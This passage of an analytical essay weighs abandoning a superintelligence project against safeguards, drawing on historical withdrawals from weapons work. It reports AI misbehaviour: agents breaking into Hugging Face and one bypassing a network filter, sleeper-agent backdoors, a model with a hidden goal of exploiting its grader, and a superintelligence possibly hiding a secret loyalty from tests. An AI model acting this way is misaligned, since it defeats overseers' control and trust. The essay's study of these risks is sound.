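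Joseph Rotblat had far more influence after the war. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for that work. He might have done some of this even if he had stayed at Los Alamos, since several colleagues who stayed also campaigned against nuclear weapons. He did not think he had found a rule for others to follow, and he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar war came.

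### The United States gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The declassified papers in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, show that the administration had several motives. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in April because he expected public criticism, which the Vietnam War had made worse. The president's scientific advisers recommended ending all offensive work. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent the White House studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little military use. Nixon also wanted to look like a peacemaker.

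Laird objected to treating chemical and biological weapons as one subject, as the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records. Separating them let Nixon give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones for retaliation. His officials did not assume that Moscow would do the same. They kept a defensive research programme, partly to guard against technological surprise, and asked for better intelligence on other countries. The United States also still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

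The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. But the CIA secretly kept a small store against the president's order, including 100 grams of anthrax, until a Senate investigation exposed it in 1975.

Meanwhile, Britain had proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, then agreed to negotiate in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers removed Britain's provisions for on-site inspection and its ban on research. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

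The Soviet programme became the largest any country has ever run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It had 40 to 50 research and production sites, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make biological agents, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them.

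It is unclear whether Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that an American programme continued in secret. They had been feeding Moscow false information about such weapons since 1965, and the White House learned of the scheme only in 1971. In a history quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. But Leitenberg testified two years later that, after interviewing former officials and scientists, he did not think the deception had affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right, because a mistaken belief could have increased anthrax production within a programme that would have existed anyway.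 Wampler suggests that the discovery of the CIA's store was also a likely motive. That discovery may have helped to keep the programme going, but it came four years too late to explain the expansion.

The American renunciation of biological weapons doesn't seem to have caused the Soviet programme, which began in 1928, when no other country had one. But earlier American work did help it, and abandoning a project doesn't remove what rivals have already learned from it. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons.

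The United States lost little from the Soviet deception, because Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the American mainland except Alaska. The danger fell on Europe and China, and an American stock of anthrax would probably not have protected them better than nuclear weapons did. The clearest evidence of Soviet cheating came only in October 1989, nearly 18 years after the Soviet programme began expanding, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it, and his own officers habitually lied to him.

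Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised to close it, but he left its managers in their posts. Western aid later opened many of the nominally civilian sites and converted them to ordinary research, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. The convention did give London and Washington a standard to hold Moscow to, which they would have lacked if each side had only made a promise. Even so, the Bush administration rejected a plan to add monitoring in 2001, partly because it doubted that monitors would catch cheating.

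### Scientists boycott Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles that would rely largely on weapons in space. Critics called it Star Wars. Its managers began recruiting university scientists in the spring of 1985 and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund of Cornell University responded with a petition whose signers promised not to seek or accept SDI money. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar one at the University of Illinois.

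The organisers wanted to deny the programme respectability and did not expect to leave it without physicists. The pledge, in the version held by the American Physical Society, argues that scientists who took part would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme and help it win support in Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin made the same point to Physics Today in July 1985, saying that each grant application would imply an endorsement that no disclaimer could cancel.

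By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. Physics Today reported majorities in 59 physics departments, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, 57 per cent of the faculty in the top 20 departments had signed. Many signatories probably gave up little by refusing. The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, for example, was unlikely to have wanted a grant for missile defence. But the programme's managers could not easily claim that he and the other Nobel laureates who signed were ignorant of physics.

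In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut wrote that the main reason for the boycott was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only "imaginary protection". The claim about protection has held up well, since nobody has built the shield Reagan described. Whether SDI would have made war more likely was never tested, because that depended on how Moscow would react to a working shield. Supporters of SDI feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in laser weapons, but American visitors to the Soviet test site at Sary Shagan in 1989 found lasers far too weak to shoot down a missile.

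The work went on at government laboratories and defence companies. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, as the critics had hoped. But budget deficits and better relations with Moscow also made the shield less attractive, so it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed. In 1993, after SDI had cost about $30 billion, the Clinton administration replaced it with an agency that continued a more modest version.

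### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, a job that had taken analysts many hours. Google supplied some of the image recognition and said that its tools only flagged images for people to review and were for "non-offensive uses". In spring 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull the company out of the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". They argued that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the work any less risky for Google, whose business depended on the trust of billions of users.

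On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but he said Google would keep working with the military in fields such as cybersecurity and training. Google continued its AI research and its sales to the Pentagon.

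The employees were right that other companies would take part. Palantir, a data analysis firm, became the main contractor, and in 2024 the army gave it a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. By then the system not only labelled footage but also combined reports from many sensors and helped officers choose targets. Google's departure may have delayed the programme by some months and deprived it of some good engineers, but it did not stop the programme from growing.

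The principles restrained Google for a while. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because, it said, it could not be sure the work would fit them. But on 4 February 2025 the company removed its list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead". They offered no evidence that Google's refusal to make weapons had weakened any democracy. Other companies had once replaced Google, but by mid-2026 its Gemini model was among the replacements for Claude at the Pentagon.

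### Comparing the four withdrawals

| Who withdrew | Belief about rivals | Was it true? | Did the work continue? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Germany might build a bomb first | No, and he left when he learned this | Yes, without visible delay | He later campaigned for disarmament |
| The United States, 1969 | Others might keep biological weapons, but America need not match them | Yes | Not in the American army, but it expanded in the Soviet Union | A treaty without inspections |
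| Academic scientists, 1985–86 | A missile shield would make nuclear war with Moscow more likely | Untested | Yes, in laboratories and companies | SDI lost some respectability, with an unclear effect on funding |
| Google, 2018 | Other companies would take part anyway | Yes | Yes, mainly under Palantir | A ban on weapons work that lasted until 2025 |

Much of the difference in results comes from how much of the work each party could stop. Nixon could close the army's laboratories and forbid any American company to replace them. Google could withdraw only its own staff, and the government could hire Palantir instead. Rotblat and the SDI scientists had even less control, so they had to rely mostly on persuading others. Unlike Rotblat's departure, the SDI boycott was organised to do that, which is one reason thousands of people joined it and nobody followed him.

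False beliefs about a rival helped to start or enlarge several of these programmes, but the Manhattan Project shows that such a belief may be corrected too late to stop the work. By the time the truth about Germany was certain, the laboratory had a nearly finished weapon and another enemy to use it against. If the leaders of a superintelligence project justify it by pointing to China, they could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence about China would make them stop, and who would judge it. If they cannot name any such evidence, China is probably not their real reason for continuing.

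### How superintelligence differs

The Manhattan Project had one customer and, until 1945, one product, so it had only military reasons to continue when the German threat disappeared. A company building superintelligence also expects to sell it to hospitals, banks and software firms, so learning that no rival was close would weaken its motive even less. But an AI engineer who resigns today can usually say why, and no general can keep the reason secret for forty years. Confidentiality agreements and classified contracts may still limit what the engineer can reveal.

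The SDI boycott had two advantages that opponents of superintelligence lack. Congress funded SDI and listened to physicists, whereas private investors and customers pay for most AI research. The boycott's signers could also argue that the missile shield would not work. People who fear the military misuse of superintelligence have to argue that it might work very well, which will make some governments want it more.

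Maven was a narrow tool, and Google could leave it without losing anything important to its business. A general model is harder to separate from its military uses, so a developer that wanted to be sure of contributing nothing to an army might have to close the whole project. It would give up far more than Google did, and the army might lose little if a close competitor remained.

The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is the closest precedent for a state abandoning superintelligence, but it was unusually easy. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers considered of little use, and he kept a nuclear arsenal that made Soviet cheating survivable. People expect superintelligence to be useful, and nuclear weapons would be a poor response to untraceable cyberattacks by a rival that cheated. If the rival's system were improving itself quickly, discovering the deception after 18 years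 would be far too late. A state that abandoned superintelligence because a rival promised to do the same would need a way to find out within months if the rival broke that promise.

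## Measures that could reduce the danger without abandonment

A project's leaders may be able to make misuse less likely without giving up the project. The fourth premise of the case for abandonment is that no less drastic measure would lower the expected harm as much. Whether that is true depends partly on how much abandonment would lower that harm.

If a project stops, its rivals gain a share *r* (the replacement rate) of its chance of finishing first, and their superintelligence leads to grave misuse with probability *q*. Safeguards therefore reduce the danger as much as abandonment would once they bring the project's own misuse risk down to *r* × *q*. In the earlier invented example, the project's risk was 0.10 and its rivals' was 0.25. At a replacement rate of 0.3, safeguards would have to cut the project's risk by a quarter, to 0.075. At 0.1, they would have to cut it by three quarters,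 to 0.025. At 0.9, abandonment would raise the total risk even if the project added no new safeguards.

Safeguards compare well with abandonment when rivals are close behind, but the case for them needs much stronger evidence when nobody else could build superintelligence. Their value also depends on whom they restrain, since a measure that prevents theft may do nothing to stop a president from misusing the system.

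### Security against theft

A project can keep its model's weights on computers without an internet connection, let only a few employees handle them, and restrict how much data can leave the building each day. A thief might then need months to smuggle out a full copy. These steps protect against theft by foreign intelligence services, criminals and armed groups.

Good security will stop most criminals, but probably not the best-equipped states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that a company may be unable to keep determined states out unless its government helps.

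An intelligence agency that helps guard the weights knows where they are and has its own people on the site, so it could take them more easily. Someone who mainly fears a coup in Washington should therefore hesitate to accept this help, though it is probably worth accepting if the main fear is theft by Russia or China.

### Dividing authority

A coup is easier if one person can direct the system. Nuclear forces have long required two people to act together before a launch. A project could similarly encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people, so that the system would carry out a sensitive task only if enough of them agreed.

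Suppose five people hold parts of the key, any three can unlock the system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of going along with a coup. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three go along is about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five would lower it to 0.001 per cent but make the system hard to use in an emergency. If each person had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, the five-person rule would block a legitimate use 41 per cent of the time, and the three-person rule less than 1 per cent of the time.

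These invented figures are no longer reassuring if one person can influence all the key-holders. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a president has appointed or intimidated all five, the risk under the three-person rule rises to nearly 6 per cent. Different institutions, such as the courts, the legislature and the company, should therefore each choose some of the key-holders. The arrangement also fails if anyone has a complete copy of the model that the key-holders don't control, as the Pentagon had with Claude.

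Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board with legal power to approve or reject the national project's main decisions, especially on training new models and giving existing ones wider permissions. Technical experts in AI risk would sit on it, and they would be well placed to judge whether a model is safe to train, but less able to judge whether a war is lawful or an emergency decree is genuine. She also wants a separate division to plan for crises, including theft of the weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power, though a plan for the latter would be useful only if the planners were not among those insiders.

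### Checking for hidden loyalties

Dividing the key gives no protection if the system secretly serves one person. A staff member could train it to behave normally until it receives a certain signal, and then to follow that person's orders. To prevent this, a project can keep a record of all its training data, require two people to approve every change to the training code, and have a separate team look for suspicious behaviour in the finished model.

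Experiments with existing models show that such checks are necessary and sometimes work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal of exploiting errors in the software that graded its answers. Three teams found the goal. The fourth team failed to find it, and was the only one that could question the model but not see its weights or training data.

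A superintelligence with a secret loyalty might recognise a test and hide the loyalty much better than these models did. Careful records of the training process would still help, because people and ordinary software would have made them before the system could deceive anyone.

### Outside auditors

The failure of that fourth team suggests that outside auditors need access to the weights and training records. With that access, they could check a developer's security claims, look for hidden loyalties in the model and confirm that nobody had bypassed the divided key. These audits would mainly guard against misuse by the developer and its staff.

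Auditors paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient, and a developer can ignore a report that nobody else reads. A larger problem is that neither Anthropic nor an auditor at its offices can see what military officers type into Claude on a classified network. Government officials with security clearances could, including the inspectors general who investigate abuses within federal agencies. But a president can try to remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. Auditors who reported to Congress or a court would be harder to remove.

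### Leaving out dangerous abilities

A developer can also choose not to build some abilities. Aguirre's proposal to build only "Tool AI" would do this on a large scale. A project that followed it would in effect give up superintelligence, so the proposal is closer to abandonment than to a safeguard.

Developers can leave specific dangerous material out of a model's training data without abandoning the project. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons. The resulting model did much worse on questions about such weapons but about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. It also remained resistant to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. This makes the method more durable than training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because a thief or an army that copies the weights cannot easily restore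 the missing knowledge.

Even if developers remove dangerous biology from a model's training data, the model could still use such information when somebody supplies it in a prompt, and a superintelligence might work out the missing biology from the chemistry it was trained on. Filtering would also be much harder to apply to cyber operations or military planning, since a system good enough at software and logistics to be worth selling can also be used to attack them.

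### Helping defenders first

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its system can let defenders use it before anyone else. For example, if a model can find software weaknesses, the developer can spend several months using it to help hospitals, power companies and foreign governments repair them. Anthropic's offer of Mythos to agencies for network defence followed this approach. The repairs protect against cyberattacks by any state, including the developer's own, and remain useful even if people who would misuse the system later take control of the project.

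But patches take time to reach users, and they reveal the flaws they fix. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from Firefox's fixes. The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender, even though the same agency may protect one country's networks and break into another's. And more secure software does not protect citizens from surveillance by their own government.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, especially biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. This is a good objection to making defence the whole strategy, but a weak reason for a developer to withhold the defensive tools it has.

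### Deciding in advance when to stop

A project can set the conditions for stopping in advance. If it waits for a crisis, it will decide under pressure, with a nearly finished product and impatient investors. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends risk thresholds at which work must halt, and checkpoints at which developers must show that the next stage is safe. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The threshold for reporting a dangerous ability should be well below the threshold for stopping, so that leaders have time to act.

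Reports also have to reach the right people quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling the reporting system on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also let engineers raise objections anonymously through a representative, and give them a right to have those objections resolved, not just recorded.

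Her plan allows a form of abandonment. Leaders would "retain the option" of giving up the goal of building AGI quickly if they saw compelling evidence that nobody could do so safely. They would also plan from the start for what to do with a decisive military advantage, and would turn to diplomacy if they could find no way to use it without violence or the loss of other states' sovereignty. Most proposals for a national project end with victory and don't plan for these cases. But the evidence she has in mind is mostly about whether developers can control the system. A government that controlled it perfectly and wanted to use it for conquest would have no reason to take that option.

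Stopping rules for military misuse would need different triggers. A project could promise to stop if a government dismissed its auditors, demanded a complete copy of the weights without conditions, or ordered engineers to turn off usage logging. Such events are easier to recognise than a model's intentions, but they might come too late, because a government prepared to do these things might seize the system before the project could shut it down.

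Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge shows that whoever writes a rule can usually rewrite it. A rule is harder to change if a court can enforce it or an outside body has to approve amendments. Setting the rule early also helps, because no one yet has a finished model to give up.

### When obedience makes misuse easier

Many safeguards depend on a system that does what its developers intend. But in *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a powerful system whose goals match its owner's also creates a substantial risk, because the owner may want something terrible. They accept that a system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe too.

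Making a system more obedient lowers the total risk only if the person it obeys is less dangerous than the system would be by itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system that escapes control has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the holder of an obedient system has a 10 per cent chance of misusing it. If the system has a 60 per cent chance of being obedient, the total risk is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. Research that raises the chance of obedience to 90 per cent lowers the total risk to 0.14, although the part that comes from misuse rises from 0.06 to 0.09. If the holder were more than 50 per cent likely to misuse the system, the same research would increase the total risk.

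Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that, in principle, developers could align a system without making it easier to misuse. For example, a system with good values of its own might refuse to help with a massacre, whoever gave the order. They doubt that current methods achieve this, and argue that many plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They recommend making models harder to trick, developing ways to contain systems that nobody fully trusts and, above all, improving governance.

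A system with its own values carries a risk too, since its developers may have chosen those values badly or failed to instil them. They could partly address this by making the system follow an approval procedure rather than one person's orders. It would carry out a grave order only if the required key-holders had approved it, much as a bank's computer refuses a large transfer that only one director has signed. The system would not have to settle moral questions, but the safeguard would depend on the procedure being free of corruption.

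### Export controls and limits on computing power

The measures so far happen inside one project, but states can also restrict the chips that any project needs. Export controls are the simplest way, since the United States can impose them without a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

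Export controls on chips may delay aggression or repression by China, but they cannot restrain the country that imposes them. The evidence that they work is mixed. Bessent said China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he was defending his government's policy, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. He also said that China had ordered few H200s while trying to build its own chips. If it succeeds, Washington will lose much of its influence over Chinese projects.

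A limit that binds both sides would be fairer and would cover misuse by either government. States could agree to cap the amount of computing used to train a model, then check each other's compliance. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could keep a register of the buyers. They could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded signal from a known location and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Inspectors could then visit the largest data centres and compare their records and electricity use with what the owners had declared.

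Hendrycks and colleagues propose location checks to keep chips away from terrorists. The same technology could support a treaty, but it is not ready. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the national project to include a team that develops it, and Barnett and Scher list about 400 unanswered research questions about governing AI, many of them on this subject. Better training methods would let a cheater do more with fewer chips, so verified limits are most useful while the largest models still need data centres too big to hide. That is a reason to begin soon.

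### A moratorium

Verified limits would make a moratorium possible. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to destroy humanity by default. They want states to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. States could build it now without agreeing on when to use it. The halt might last for decades.

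They compare this plan with three alternatives and rate how much of each danger would remain:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse by rogue actors | War | Authoritarian lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

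The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they favour the halt. But the table helps explain why people disagree about a national project. The project scores well on misuse because "misuse" here mostly means misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors. Military misuse by a state falls mainly under war and authoritarian lock-in, where the project has the worst ratings.

A moratorium would prevent every state from misusing superintelligence for as long as it lasted, which no safeguard inside a project can do. Armies would still have existing AI systems. The powers needed to enforce a halt might also help a government watch its citizens, which may be why Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in as medium even under their preferred plan.

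The political obstacle is large. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Voters or a serious accident could change that, but a project's leaders cannot count on either.

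### A joint international project

Several states could build superintelligence together and share control of it. If American, Chinese and European officials each held part of the key, none could use the system without the others' consent. Members would also have less reason to race one another. This arrangement would protect members from one another better than any domestic safeguard.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans still had a monopoly. A shared AI project would end the leader's advantage, so a state that is behind might want to join for the same reason that the leader would refuse.

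The members could also agree to misuse the system. Governments that would never help each other invade a neighbour might all be willing to let each member use it to track dissidents. The country hosting the data centre could send soldiers to seize it, although dividing the key and spreading the computers across several countries would make this harder.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can restrain each other without trusting each other. Under their plan for mutual assured AI malfunction, a state would threaten to disrupt a rival's project in escalating steps. The state might begin with covert operations to spoil a training run, then use cyberattacks to disable equipment, and bomb the data centre only if everything else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary industry pauses cannot restrain states, because governments will still want military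 AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several ways to keep threats to sabotage rival AI projects from causing a war. States would say in advance which steps they would take and in what order, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of them to avoid false alarms. The threats are meant to deter any state from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, so the plan mainly addresses aggression by a state with a decisive military advantage. It does not protect people whose government uses a weaker system against them.

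Hendrycks and colleagues think the mutual threat already exists, because data centres are easy to attack. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. For the threat to work, each government must believe that superintelligence is near, that a rival believes this too, and that the rival would attack and either succeed or start a total war. Governments have rarely carried out preventive attacks, even against clearer dangers. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons after correctly judging that nobody would stop it by force, and a superintelligence is much harder to recognise in advance than a bomb.

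He also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. It might delay a project by a few months, and it would become harder as AI systems took over checking each other's work. Missile strikes would be more effective, but it is hard to see how a state could bomb another nuclear power's data centres and be confident the fighting would stop there.

Barnett and Scher point to a conflict with ordinary security. For the threat to remain credible, a project must be secure enough to keep terrorists out, yet open enough for foreign spies to watch and disrupt it. A developer that improves its protection against theft may weaken the deterrent. Under the proposal, states may restrain each other for a time, but a lasting peace would need an arrangement less likely to fail in a crisis.

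### Rules on military AI

Existing law restrains military uses of AI much less than civilian ones. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on the subject, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments wanted to keep defence in national hands, and the Act's preamble says international law is a more suitable framework for regulating military AI. A company that sells a model to both civilians and an army still has duties under the Act, but they do not limit what the army does with the model.

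The Pentagon sets most American policy on autonomous weapons itself. Its 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before the military develops or uses them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive does not define how much judgement is appropriate, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon still wants more of them. In October it announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, partly because its purchasing was not keeping pace with the technology.

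Congress could make firmer rules. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons last summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such rules usually go in the annual defence bill, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, and the final bill was still unresolved in mid-November. The same article reports that the administration has denied that Congress can limit its power or has refused to follow Congress's directions. Congress could then cut off money, but a law the executive ignores does little to restrain it.

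The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar commitment in November 2024. Two years later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The agreement also has no published definition of a major operation or of involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

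Even a precise promise of human control would address only part of the danger. It might prevent a war that starts because a machine misreads a radar signal, but misuse is usually something a person orders. A general who used a superintelligence to plan an invasion would not break the promise, because a human would be involved throughout.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November without a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks take place under a 1980 convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block everyone else. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether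 it should be binding. That is progress after more than ten years of discussion, but the instrument would cover weapons that choose their own targets, and most of the ways a government could misuse superintelligence, from surveillance to planning a war, need no such weapon.

### The pauses and accords of 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then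 paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra was competing for first place.

Anthropic paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks that summer, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and in November it delayed its next large training run. Both companies were responding mainly to the danger that models would escape their restrictions or that outsiders would break in. Neither made restarting depend on how armed forces used its models.

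Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a wider slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more than visiting auditors but still could not see a classified network.

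On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that they will have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

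The companies are also due to publish, by the end of December, a timetable for controls covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes the White House as saying that these controls should stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". That wording would not cover a cyberattack ordered by the Pentagon. The government oversees the accord but is also one of the companies' most powerful customers, so it has little reason to extend the accord to its own conduct.

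The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, though only the Americans call the subject "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November. The channel could keep an accident, such as an escaped agent attacking a foreign network, from being mistaken for an act of war, but it does not limit what either military may do deliberately.

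Of these steps, only the promise Bessent described concerns military use directly, and it is unwritten. The others may reduce theft and loss of control. They also give companies and governments practice in slowing down together, which could help them later negotiate limits on military use.

### What a project can do alone

The table ranks the measures from those a project can adopt by itself to those that need several governments.

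| Measure | Who else has to agree | Misuse it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaving out dangerous abilities | Nobody | Biological attacks, including by thieves |
| 2. Checks for hidden loyalties | Nobody | Coups by insiders |
| 3. Early release of defensive tools | Nobody, but defenders must use them | Cyberattacks |
| 4. Rules for when to stop | Nobody, but outsiders make them harder to drop | Depends on the triggers |
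| 5. Divided authority | Independent key-holders, and the state if it has a copy | Coups and misuse by the developer |
| 6. Outside auditors | Auditors, and the state for classified uses | Misuse by the developer |
| 7. Security against theft | The home government, for the highest level | Theft |
| 8. Export controls | The home government | Aggression or repression by rivals |
| 9. Threatened sabotage | At least two states | Aggression by a state seeking dominance |
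| 10. Verified limits on computing | The main AI powers | Misuse by any state that is bound |
| 11. A moratorium | The main AI powers | All misuse of superintelligence, while it lasts |
| 12. A joint project | The main AI powers, which must also share control | Aggression between members |

A company that adopted the first four measures and began the next three could substantially reduce the risk from thieves, terrorists and plotters on its own staff. If those people account for most of the danger, or if rivals would quickly replace the company, the fourth premise is probably false.

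The premise is much harder to reject when the main danger is the project's own government. No measure that a company can adopt alone would reliably stop a determined government that had the finished system, and the measures that might stop it need the consent of that government or of others. If nobody else could build the system, abandoning the project could lower the risk more than anything else the company could do.
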